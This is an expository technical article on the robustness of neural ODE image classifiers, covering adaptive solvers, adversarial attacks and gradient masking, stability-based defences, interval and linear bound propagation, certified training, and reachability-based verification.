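# Certified training and robustness verification of neural ODE image classifiers

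## Neural ODE image classifiers and what it means to certify them

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model that transforms its input by solving a differential equation in which a neural network supplies the rate of change. A neural ODE image classifier replaces some of the layers in a conventional classifier with a vector that evolves continuously over an artificial time, and a numerical solver computes its final value. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model and tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Replacing the six residual blocks of a small residual network with an ODE solver barely changed the test error (from 0.41% to 0.42%) and cut the number of trainable parameters from 0.60 million to 0.22 million.

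All kinds of image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network outputs the wrong class. Certifying a classifier on an image means proving that no alteration below a stated size changes its output class. Workable proof methods for ordinary layered networks have existed since about 2018, and most of them track upper and lower bounds on every value inside the network. These methods do not carry over directly to neural ODEs, because the solver takes different steps for different images.

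### The differential equation and the residual network

At the core of the model is an initial value problem: a starting state, and a rule for how the state changes from there.

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = g(z(t), t), \quad z(0) = z_0, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad z(T) = z_0 + \int_0^T g(z(t), t)\, dt .$$

Here the vector $z(t)$ is the hidden state, and the neural network $g$ is called the dynamics network. The end time $T$ is fixed in advance. The ODE block is the part of the classifier that takes $z(0)$ to $z(T)$.

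The integral almost never has a closed formula, so a solver approximates it in steps. Euler's method is the simplest. It evaluates the slope at the current point and follows it in a straight line for a short time $h$:

$$z(t+h) \approx z(t) + h \cdot g(z(t), t).$$

This is also the formula for a residual block, which adds the block's output to its input. Taking $N$ Euler steps of size $1/N$ from time 0 to time 1 gives a residual network with $N$ blocks that all share one set of weights. The original residual block also applied an activation function after the addition, but Avelin and Nyström (2019), in *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with Constant Weights*, explain that the block matches Euler's method only without this activation. The inventors of the residual network removed it themselves in a follow-up. Avelin and Nyström proved that, if the weights stay bounded and the training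 loss includes a suitable penalty, training the shared-weight network approaches training the neural ODE as $N$ grows, with a discrepancy that shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$. In their experiments, the rate varied considerably between problems.

### A running example

*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces GAINS, the central framework in this subject, for certifying and training neural ODEs. The paper's image classifier is small enough to describe completely, which makes it a convenient example for what follows.

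| Stage | Output size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 convolution, stride 2, then ReLU | 32 × 12 × 12 | 832 |
| 5×5 convolution, stride 2, then ReLU | 32 × 4 × 4 = 512 | 25,632 |
| ODE block, from time 0 to $T = 1$ | 512 | 19,072 |
| Average pooling | 32 | 0 |
| Linear layer | 10 | 330 |

A convolution slides a small set of weights over the image, and a stride of 2 moves it two pixels at a time, which roughly halves the width and height. ReLU, the activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. The two convolutions reduce the 784 pixels to a state of 512 numbers, arranged as 32 channels of 4×4. The solver evolves this state from time 0 to time 1. Pooling then averages each channel to one number, and the linear layer converts the 32 averages into ten scores, or logits, one per digit. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The parameter counts in the table follow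 from the layer sizes and add up to 45,866, the total that Zeqiri and colleagues give.

The ODE block's dynamics network $g$ has two 3×3 convolutions, each followed by a ReLU. Each convolution takes 33 channels, 32 from its input and one filled with the current time $t$, so successive solver steps share weights but compute slightly different functions. Because $g$ ends in a ReLU, its output is never negative, so none of the 512 numbers in the state can decrease over time in the exact solution.

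### How an adaptive solver sets its steps

Euler's method with a fixed $h$ wastes effort where the state changes slowly and loses accuracy where it changes fast. Adaptive solvers adjust $h$ as they go. From the current time they compute the next state twice, using two methods of different order. (The order $p$ of a method describes how quickly its error falls as the step shrinks.) Both results, $\hat z^1$ and $\hat z^2$, are weighted sums of several evaluations of $g$, and the difference between them serves as an estimate of the error:

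$$\delta = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_j \big| \hat z^1_j - \hat z^2_j \big| ,$$

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the state and $\tau$ is the error that the user is prepared to tolerate. A $\delta$ of 1 means that the estimated error equals the tolerance. If $\delta$ exceeds 1 the solver rejects the step, returns to time $t$ and tries again with a smaller $h$. Otherwise it accepts the step and moves on to $t+h$. In both cases it resets the step size by the rule

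$$h \leftarrow h \cdot \delta^{-1/p}.$$

The exponent comes from assuming that the estimated error scales like $h^p$. Multiplying $h$ by a factor $s$ then multiplies $\delta$ by $s^p$, so $s = \delta^{-1/p}$ brings $\delta$ to exactly 1. With $p = 5$, a $\delta$ of 32 halves the step and a $\delta$ of 1/32 doubles it. For the running example, Zeqiri and colleagues used dopri5, a popular fifth-order solver, with $\tau = 0.005$, but they modified the step rule.

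The designer therefore no longer chooses the network's depth. Chen and colleagues suggest treating the number of times the solver evaluates $g$ as an implicit number of layers. In their experiments this number grew during training. It also depends on the input, since an image whose state changes abruptly needs more steps than one whose state changes gradually. An image's solver trajectory is the sequence of (time, step size) pairs that the solver used for it, and two images that differ in one pixel can have different trajectories.

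### Robustness, attacks and proofs

Write $f(x)$ for the ten logits that the classifier outputs on image $x$, and $c$ for the correct class. The classifier is robust at $x$ with perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ if

$$f_c(x') > f_i(x') \quad \text{for every } i \neq c \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ measures the largest change to any single pixel. With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows all pixels to change simultaneously and independently, each by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. For a neural ODE, $f$ could mean either the exact solution of the differential equation or the output of the program that approximates it. Deployed classifiers use only the approximation, so a guarantee for them must account for the solver.

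One way to investigate robustness is to look for a counterexample. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied to this problem. PGD starts at a random point in the allowed region and repeats

$$x'_{n+1} = \Pi\left( x'_n + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big( \nabla_{x'} \mathcal{L}(f(x'_n), c) \big) \right),$$

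where $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that measures how wrong the classifier is. Each iteration moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in whichever direction increases the loss, and $\Pi$ projects the result back into the allowed region. To attack the running example, Zeqiri and colleagues ran 200 iterations with $\alpha = 1/40$ on each of the first 1,000 test images.

An attack can prove that a classifier is not robust by finding an image that violates the definition of robustness, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the classifier is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) gives an example in which PGD, run for 200 iterations with ten random restarts at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, failed to change the classification of a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search of the same region found a perturbation that the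 network classified as a two.

The alternative is a verifier, a program that tries to prove the inequality above for all $x'$ in the region. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Exact verifiers always reach the right verdict, but the problem they solve is NP-complete for ReLU networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, an early exact method, could take several hours on a single example for a network with 300 neurons. The first convolution of the running example has 4,608 neurons. In practice people mostly use incomplete verifiers, which are fast and sound but sometimes fail to prove true statements.

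Attacked accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and that a sound verifier proves robust. It is the main metric in *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training. The true share of robust images lies between the two. Attacked accuracy cannot be lower than the true share because a robust image survives every attack, and certified accuracy cannot be higher because a sound verifier certifies only robust images. If 900 of 1,000 images survive PGD and the verifier proves 850 robust, true robust accuracy is between 85% and 90%, and the status of 50 images is unknown. A better attack might succeed on some of these, or a more precise verifier might prove some of them robust, without any change to the classifier.

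### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Most incomplete verifiers work by bound propagation. They start with the range of values each pixel can take and compute, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. Two versions of bound propagation are relevant to neural ODEs.

In interval bound propagation every neuron gets a lower number $l$ and an upper number $u$. For an affine layer $x \mapsto Wx + b$, which covers convolutions and average pooling too, it is easiest to describe the ranges by their midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$. The layer maps them to

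$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r ,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU one applies the function to both ends, so $[l, u]$ becomes $[\max(l,0), \max(u,0)]$. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network, according to Gowal and colleagues. Its weakness is that it treats neurons as independent. If two neurons always rise and fall together, their difference may hardly vary, but interval arithmetic will subtract the lowest value of one from the highest value of the other all the same.

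Linear bound propagation keeps track of such connections. Instead of two numbers, each neuron gets two linear functions of the previous layer's neurons, one below it and one above. An affine layer is already linear, so it is its own upper and lower bound and loses nothing. For a ReLU the treatment depends on the range $[l, u]$ of its input. If $l \ge 0$ the ReLU is just the identity, and if $u \le 0$ it is just zero. In the remaining case, $l < 0 < u$, one encloses its bent graph between two straight lines:

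$$\lambda x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(x - l), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1 .$$

The upper line joins the two endpoints of the graph. Any slope $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. GAINS follows the common policy of taking $\lambda = 1$ if $u \ge -l$ and $\lambda = 0$ otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lines. Zhang and colleagues' CROWN method, which can vary the lower slope, certified perturbations up to 26% larger than an earlier method that forced both lines to have the same slope.

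To bound an output, the verifier writes it as a linear function of the last layer of neurons, substitutes those neurons' bounds, and repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. For an upper bound on the output, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. The result is a linear function $a \cdot x' + k$ of the image, and its maximum over the allowed region is $a \cdot x + k + \varepsilon \sum_j |a_j|$.

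Here is a complete example with one Euler step. Let the state be a single number $z$ that may lie anywhere in $[0, 1]$, let $g(z) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(2z - 1)$, and let $h = 1/2$. The new state is

$$z' = z - \tfrac12 \mathrm{ReLU}(2z - 1).$$

For $z$ below one half, the ReLU is zero, so $z' = z$. Above one half, $z' = z - z + \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. So the true range of $z'$ is $[0, 0.5]$.

Interval propagation starts with the affine part, $2z-1$. It maps the midpoint 0.5 to $2 \cdot 0.5 - 1 = 0$ and the half-width 0.5 to 1, so $2z-1$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and its ReLU lies in $[0, 1]$. Subtracting half of that from $z$ gives $[0 - 0.5,\; 1 - 0] = [-0.5, 1]$. This interval is 1.5 times as wide as the input range, although the true range is only half as wide as the input range.

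For the linear bounds, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$. The lower line has slope 1, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z-1) \ge 2z - 1$, and therefore $z' \le z - \tfrac12(2z - 1) = 0.5$. The upper line gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z-1) \le \tfrac12(2z - 1 + 1) = z$, and therefore $z' \ge z - \tfrac12 z = \tfrac12 z \ge 0$. The result, $[0, 0.5]$, is the exact range of $z'$. If a classifier outputs one class when $z' < 0.75$ and another class otherwise, linear bounds prove that it is robust on this region, which interval bounds cannot do.

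Linear bounds happen to be exact in this example, but they are not exact in general, and with $\lambda = 0$ the upper bound would have been 1. They are also not always the tighter of the two kinds of bound, so GAINS computes both and keeps the tighter one for each neuron. For the final decision, a verifier can do better by bounding the difference $f_i - f_c$ directly than by bounding each logit separately and subtracting. In the running example everything after the ODE block is affine, so this difference is a single linear function of the 512 numbers in $z(1)$.

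### Training on the worst case

Bounds of this sort tend to be far too loose on a network that nobody trained with them in mind. Certified training changes the network so that the bounds become useful. The ideal objective would be to minimise the average worst-case loss,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)} \left[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), c) \right], \qquad \mathcal{L}(y, c) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne c} e^{\,y_i - y_c}\Big),$$

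where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at a reasonable cost, but it is possible to trap it between two quantities. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, set this out clearly. The loss at the image that PGD finds is at most the maximum, and minimising it is adversarial training. For the other side, note that $\mathcal{L}$ increases with every gap $y_i - y_c$. Replace each gap by an upper bound from interval or linear propagation and the loss can only go up, so the result is at least the maximum. Certified training minimises this upper quantity. If it falls below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for some image, every exponential in the sum must be below 1, hence every gap is negative, and the training loss has by itself certified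 the image.

Gowal and colleagues mixed the worst-case loss with the ordinary one and raised the training radius slowly from zero, because training was unstable otherwise. They also found that training to a larger radius than the one to be certified can improve generalisation. Their most surprising result was that plain intervals were good enough, because a network trained on interval bounds adapts until those bounds are fairly tight. Later work has confirmed that the loosest bounds make the best training signal. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity, which make the loss easier to optimise. Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the best current methods for layered networks reduce this drop by training on a blend of the adversarial and certified losses.

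### What breaks when the solver adapts

All of these rules apply only to a fixed list of operations. A single solver step with known $t$ and $h$ satisfies this, because the step is a weighted sum of evaluations of $g$, and $g$ contains only convolutions and ReLUs. An adaptive solver, however, computes $h$ from $\delta$, which depends on the image.

Suppose $\delta$ ranges from $2^{-6}$ to $2^2$ over all permitted alterations of an image, as Zeqiri and colleagues assume in an illustration of the problem. With $p = 5$, the factor $\delta^{-1/p}$ then varies continuously from about 0.76 to 2.30. Let $h_0$ be the first step size. For some of the altered images, the solver rejects the first step and stays at time 0 with a new step size between $0.76\,h_0$ and $h_0$. For the others, it reaches time $h_0$ with a next step size between $h_0$ and $2.30\,h_0$. If it then accepts a second step, it can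 arrive at any time from $2h_0$ to $3.30\,h_0$, and each arrival time has its own range of possible next step sizes, so the reachable pairs of time and step size already fill a two-dimensional area.

Each path through that area unrolls into a different residual network, so a proof would have to cover infinitely many networks of varying depth. The rules still don't apply if $h$ is treated as another uncertain quantity. The term $h \cdot g(z, t)$ becomes a product of two unknowns, but the affine rule requires a fixed weight, and the power $\delta^{-1/p}$ is neither affine nor a ReLU.

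## Early claims of robustness and the stronger attacks against them

Early work on neural ODEs tested robustness with attacks rather than proving it. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups argued that the differential equation itself protects a classifier, citing high accuracy under attack. Stronger attacks then reduced some of those accuracies to zero or nearly zero.

### Trajectories that do not cross

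The first argument rests on a standard theorem that if $g$ is continuous in time and Lipschitz continuous in the state (its output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the state, for some constant $L$), then two solutions that start at different states never meet. Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, illustrated this with a state that consists of a single number. A perturbed state that starts between two neighbours, one on each side of the image's starting state, must stay between their trajectories, so its final value differs from the image's by at most the final distance between the neighbours. Ordinary convolutional networks have no such constraint, and Yan and colleagues concluded that neural ODEs are intrinsically robust. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) reaches the same conclusion from an upper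 bound on the error that adversarial noise causes, although neural ODEs satisfy only a weaker form of that bound.

Yan and colleagues compared neural ODE classifiers with convolutional networks of about the same size on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ten ImageNet classes. The networks differed only in the middle, where one had an ODE block, solved with ten Euler steps, and the other had a residual block. On MNIST, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient, left the neural ODE with 42.1% accuracy and the convolutional network with 24.0% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. When noisy images were added to the training data, PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ left the neural ODE with 64.7% and the convolutional network with 32.9%. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, these fell to 13.0% and 0.0%. On the ImageNet classes, the neural ODE's advantage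 almost disappeared (29.8% against 28.6% under PGD at 3/255). These percentages count only images that the classifier got right before the attack, so they are somewhat higher than accuracies under attack over the whole test set.

Not crossing is a much weaker property than robustness. The neighbours can move apart. Solutions of $dz/dt = 5z$ never cross, but the distance between them grows by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$ by time 1. In more than one dimension, trajectories can also pass around each other, so two neighbours no longer confine a third trajectory, and the state in the running example has 512 dimensions. The theorem also applies only to exact solutions, and numerical ones can cross. For $dz/dt = -15z$, an Euler step of 0.1 multiplies the state by $-0.5$, so the straight paths from 1 to $-0.5$ and from 2 to $-1$ meet at zero within the first step.

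Grönwall's inequality does cover all small perturbations. It bounds the final distance between two solutions by $e^{LT}$ times the initial distance. Yan and colleagues considered $L$ too difficult to bound directly, so they looked for an indirect way to keep the final distance small.

Their method, the time-invariant steady neural ODE (TisODE), first removes $t$ from the dynamics network. A trajectory that starts at $z(T')$, a state which the original trajectory reaches at time $T'$, then follows the original trajectory with a head start of $T'$. It ends at $z(T+T')$, and for $T' \le T$

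$$\| z(T+T') - z(T) \| = \left\| \int_T^{T+T'} g(z(t))\, dt \right\| \le \left\| \int_T^{2T} |g(z(t))|\, dt \right\| .$$

TisODE adds the right-hand side of this inequality to the training loss, which pushes the state to come to rest after time $T$. But the inequality only covers perturbed states that lie further along the original trajectory, and an attacker would normally push the state off that single curve. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple counterexample. If $g$ is zero everywhere, the penalty is zero and no trajectories cross, yet the ODE block passes every perturbation on unchanged.

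TisODE improved only slightly on a plain neural ODE under PGD, with accuracy rising from 13.0% to 13.2% on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and from 27.2% to 28.2% on SVHN at 5/255. Later work on certified training used TisODE as a baseline, but it already looked weak by 2021. When Kang and colleagues retrained both models without noisy images, using a fifth-order solver, PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ reduced accuracy to 0.29% for the plain neural ODE and 0.4% for TisODE.

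### Stable equilibria

Kang and colleagues wanted the ODE block to shrink perturbations. An equilibrium is a state $z^*$ where $g(z^*) = 0$, so a solution that starts there stays there. If every eigenvalue of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) of $g$ at $z^*$ has a negative real part, all states close enough to $z^*$ converge to it. For example, in one dimension, if $dz/dt = -(z - z^*)$, the distance to $z^*$ after time $T$ is $e^{-T}$ times the initial distance, which is less than 1% at $T = 5$.

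The method, SODEF, is designed to place the state $z(0)$ of every training image near an equilibrium of this kind. Computing the eigenvalues of a large Jacobian during training takes a lot of computation, so the loss uses the Jacobian's entries instead. It encourages a small $g(z(0))$, negative diagonal entries, and diagonal entries whose absolute values exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in their row. If the last two conditions hold in every row, a classical theorem guarantees that all eigenvalues have negative real parts. But the loss sums over the rows, so it does not enforce the conditions in each one. Kang and colleagues also fixed the final linear layer in advance so that the directions for different classes point as far apart as possible.

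Under PGD attacks on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, SODEF had 45.25% accuracy, compared with 1.82% for TisODE with the same feature extractor. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, SODEF had 55.59% accuracy and TisODE had 3.80%. The CIFAR-10 radius apparently refers to normalised pixel values, which would make it about 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1.

The theory's weak point is its "close enough" condition. A classifier with several classes needs several equilibria, each with its own region of attraction, and an attack can succeed by pushing $z(0)$ across the boundary of a region. SODEF does not measure the distance to that boundary, and the layers before the ODE block may amplify a small change to the image before the ODE can damp it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an exact perturbation bound is hard to derive, and they rely on experiments instead. They also prove that the ideal is unattainable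 if the states fill an open region, because making all of them equilibria would force $g$, and therefore its Jacobian, to be zero throughout that region.

### How an adaptive solver can mislead an attack

In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) also began by proposing a defense. They designed an ODE block with two weight matrices, one the negative transpose of the other, so that without the activation functions the equation would rotate the state without stretching it. They proved that the block is Lyapunov stable, meaning that for any limit on the change in its output, there is a radius within which input changes keep the output within that limit, however long the integration runs. SONet consists entirely of these blocks, while SOBlock is a ten-layer residual network with one such block in place of its first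 convolution.

Neither network was trained on adversarial examples, yet both did well against attacks on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, or about 8/255. Under 20 iterations of PGD, SOBlock kept 62.35% accuracy. The same residual network without the block kept 45.24% when trained with TRADES, a leading adversarial training method at the time.

Huang and colleagues then looked for the source of this robustness. They trained a larger version of SOBlock, and a plain neural ODE, with several solvers. PGD reduced both classifiers to 0% accuracy when they used a single step of Euler's method or of a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, although their accuracy on unaltered images was about as high as before. With dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1, SOBlock kept 71.20% accuracy after 20 iterations of PGD, and the plain neural ODE kept 42.69%. Two other adaptive solvers gave SOBlock similar protection. So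 even the stabilised design's apparent robustness depended on adaptive step sizes.

They also ran two attacks that rely less on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack replaces this loss with a hinge loss on the logits. SPSA evaluates the classifier on randomly altered images and estimates an attack direction from the changes in the output, without using gradients.

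| CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 0.031$ | Unaltered | PGD, 20 iterations | PGD, 1,000 iterations | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| Residual network with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

SOBlock was much more accurate than the adversarially trained network under PGD, but less accurate under CW. We can use two models' accuracies under an attack to judge which is more robust only if the attack works about equally well on both.

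Huang and colleagues offer gradient masking as the explanation, where a defence makes gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. With an adaptive solver, each PGD iteration changes the step sizes as well as the pixels. In one experiment with the plain neural ODE and dopri5 at a tolerance of 0.1, the solver's intermediate stop moved from time 0.262 after the first PGD iteration to 0.244 after the thousandth. At a tolerance of 0.001, the stops moved less at first, but the solver had added a step by the thousandth iteration. The switch between accepting and rejecting a step is also discontinuous, and a derivative contains no information about a nearby discontinuity. The PGD accuracies partly fit this explanation. With dopri5, a looser tolerance moved the steps more and left higher accuracy (42.69% at 0.1 against 36.19% at 0.001 for the plain neural ODE), but the pattern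 was less regular with the other two adaptive solvers.

PGD conclusively overstated the robustness of these two networks, but the evidence about the mechanism is weaker. CW also takes gradients through the solver and still reduced SOBlock to 0%, so those gradients must have contained usable information. Some of PGD's failure may come from the cross-entropy loss, which is almost flat when the classifier is very confident. Huang and colleagues didn't run CW or SPSA on TisODE or on the plain neural ODE. Their explanation also can't account for the original results of Yan and colleagues, who used fixed Euler steps. *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) reports that, with fixed solvers, attacked accuracy on MNIST also varies between Runge–Kutta methods of the same order and between step sizes.

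SOBlock's stability theorem did not prevent any of this. It guarantees that some safe radius exists for the ODE block, which could be far smaller than 0.031, and it covers neither the solver's error nor the other layers. (It also requires a small positive damping term, which the experiments set to zero.)

Another defence, proposed by Carrara and colleagues and cited in *Contractivity of neural ODEs* (2024), tunes or randomises the solver's tolerance. An attacker who computes a perturbation at one tolerance is then attacking a slightly different function from the one that classifies the image. The attack could therefore fail even if the classifier isn't robust, so a fair test has to let the attacker adapt to the new tolerance or average over the random ones.

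### The defenders' reply

Kang and colleagues knew of the masking result and tested SODEF for it by feeding it adversarial images generated on a residual network with no ODE block. If gradients are informative, a direct attack should do more damage than a transferred one, because the attacker knows the actual network. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy was 55.59% under direct PGD and only 34% under transferred PGD, and Kang and colleagues accepted masking as a possible reason. They then tested a simpler SODEF with a linear dynamics network. Its accuracy was 29.2% under the direct attack, and 43.9% and 51.3% under attacks transferred from two substitute networks. They took this as evidence that the ODE block does not mask gradients, though the result shows this only for the linear version.

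Kang and colleagues also used AutoAttack, an ensemble of three gradient-based attacks and one, called Square, that only queries the classifier's outputs. On CIFAR-10 with Euclidean radius 0.5, SODEF's accuracy under AutoAttack rose with the integration time, from 0.10% at $T = 1$ to 4.52% at $T = 6$ and 82.81% at $T = 10$. They interpret the increase as perturbations dying out over time, as the theory predicts. But an equation that shrinks perturbations also shrinks gradients by the same factor, so gradient-based attacks would weaken in any case. The results for the individual attacks suggest that this explains much of the increase. Between $T = 1$ and $T = 10$, accuracy under one gradient-based attack rose from 3.52% to 92.67%, while accuracy under Square rose only from 73.95% to 85.55%. At $T = 10$, Square was the most damaging of the four attacks, even though it used the least information.

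### Stability-trained classifiers in 2025

Researchers still train neural ODEs for stability. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) uses a bound on how fast errors grow, which depends on the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian. During training, the method repeatedly makes the smallest change to the weights that brings this norm to the desired level. Its comparison on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, used FGSM and the related FGM attack, which are weaker tests than PGD.

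In *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) argue that earlier methods stabilised the wrong regions. SODEF, for example, attracts states to individual training images, and a separate linear layer then decides the class. Their Zubov-Net gives each class $i$ one equilibrium and a learned function $W_i$, which is 0 at the equilibrium and approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. The model predicts the class with the smallest $W_i$ at time $T$. Zubov's theorem, from dynamical systems theory, gives an equation that $W_i$ must satisfy for the region where $W_i < 1$ to match the true region of attraction. The training loss penalises violations of this equation, and a further term pushes the regions of different classes apart.

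Zubov-Net classified 91.29% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a radius of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.83% under FGSM, 59.94% under ten iterations of PGD, and 44.87% under Jitter, the most damaging of the five attacks in the main comparison. The PGD figure looks unreliable. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 52.48% under the same attack. Ten iterations of PGD also did less damage to Zubov-Net than the single step of FGSM, and doubling the radius to 16/255 lowered the PGD accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points, to 59.37%. Under AutoAttack at 16/255, Zubov-Net's accuracy was 6.84%. Two earlier stability-based methods did worse (3.31% and 4.32%), so Zubov-Net may be a real improvement on them, but the four adversarially trained models in the same comparison kept between 12.25% and 25.81%.

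Zubov-Net also comes with a formula for what Luo and colleagues call a certified robustness radius:

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1 - W_y(z(0))}{L_\phi L_W},$$

where $y$ is the correct class, and $L_\phi$ and $L_W$ are Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of $W_y$. The idea is sound: the numerator measures how far the state is from the edge of its region, and the denominator limits how quickly a change to the image can use up that margin. But the proof assumes that the penalty for violating Zubov's equation is exactly zero over the whole region. Training only reduces it at sampled points, and Luo and colleagues leave the case of approximate minimisation to future work. FI-ODE, a 2022 framework, sets out to certify conditions of this kind. Without such a check, $\varepsilon^*$ is not a certificate for any trained network, and the CIFAR-10 percentages remain upper limits on robust accuracy.

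## The first certificates: reachable sets and fixed solver steps

Before researchers could bound the output of an adaptive solver, they had two ways to prove a neural ODE classifier robust. They could bound the exact solution of the differential equation and ignore the solver, or they could fix the solver's steps in advance, which turns the classifier into an ordinary layered network.

### Reachable sets of the exact flow

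The flow of a differential equation is the function that maps a starting state $z(0)$ to the final state $z(T)$. The reachable set is the set of final states that the flow produces from a given set of starting states. Control engineers have computed enclosures of reachable sets for decades, for example to show that a car never gets too close to the one ahead. To certify an image classifier with the same computation, one bounds the outputs of the layers before the ODE block to get a set of possible starting states, encloses the reachable set, passes the enclosure through the remaining layers, and checks that the correct class has the largest logit everywhere in the resulting set.

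Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, built a tool for this called NNVODE, which accepts any sequence of ordinary layers and ODE blocks. They tested it on six MNIST classifiers, each with one ODE block. In all six, the dynamics network had no activation functions, so $g(z) = Az + b$ for some matrix $A$ and vector $b$. This equation does have a closed formula:

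$$z(T) = e^{AT} z(0) + \int_0^T e^{As}\, b \; ds ,$$

where $e^{AT}$ is the matrix exponential. The integral does not depend on $z(0)$, so the whole ODE block is equivalent to a single affine layer with weight matrix $e^{AT}$.

NNVODE represents sets of states as star sets. A star set consists of all points $v_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ whose coefficients $\alpha_i$ satisfy a list of linear inequalities. An affine layer transforms the centre $v_0$ and the directions $v_i$ but leaves the inequalities unchanged, so it loses no precision. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used an approximate version of the method for the ReLU layers before the block, which loses some precision.

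Each test used 50 random images. The table shows the largest radius at which all 784 pixels were altered, and the largest at which only 80 were.

| Layers before the ODE block | State size | Proved robust, all pixels, 2/255 | Time per image | Proved robust, 80 pixels, 0.1 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small | 10 | 98% | 0.12 s | 98% | 0.03 s |
| Fully connected, medium | 16 | 98% | 0.21 s | 98% | 0.04 s |
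| Fully connected, large | 16 | 96% | 0.50 s | 96% | 0.07 s |
| Convolutional, small | 676 | 86% | 17.6 s | 78% | 4.5 s |
| Convolutional, medium | 1,690 | 100% | 294 s | 100% | 182 s |
| Convolutional, large | 2,704 | 100% | 1,736 s | 100% | 779 s |

These percentages are high, but the all-pixel radius is only about 0.008. Gowal and colleagues' example of the misread eight uses a radius of 0.1, almost 13 times as large. The percentages also count every image whose predicted class cannot change, even if that class is wrong, so they are not quite certified accuracies. With 50 images, each one accounts for two percentage points.

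The large states are also less demanding than their size suggests. In the three convolutional classifiers, the dynamics network passes the state through a layer of only ten neurons, so $A$ has rank at most 10. Apart from a constant shift, the block can therefore change the state in only ten directions, even when the state has 2,704 numbers.

### Why nonlinear dynamics are harder

With activation functions in the dynamics network there is usually no closed formula, and reachability tools have to advance the set through many short time steps. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, describe a standard way to take one such step. The tool approximates the flow by a polynomial in the starting state and time, and adds an interval to cover whatever the polynomial misses. To find a valid interval, it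 guesses one and substitutes "polynomial plus guess" into the right-hand side of

$$z(t) = z(0) + \int_0^t g(z(s))\, ds .$$

If the resulting remainder lies inside the guess, the enclosure contains every true solution. If not, the tool enlarges the guess and tries again.

The computation this requires grows quickly with the size of the state. A quadratic polynomial in $n$ variables has $n(n+1)/2$ second-order terms, which is 15 for five variables and 131,328 for the 512 in the running example, and each number in the state requires its own polynomial. The enclosures also become less precise with each step, because each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, including the points that no real solution reaches. This accumulation of excess is known as the wrapping effect.

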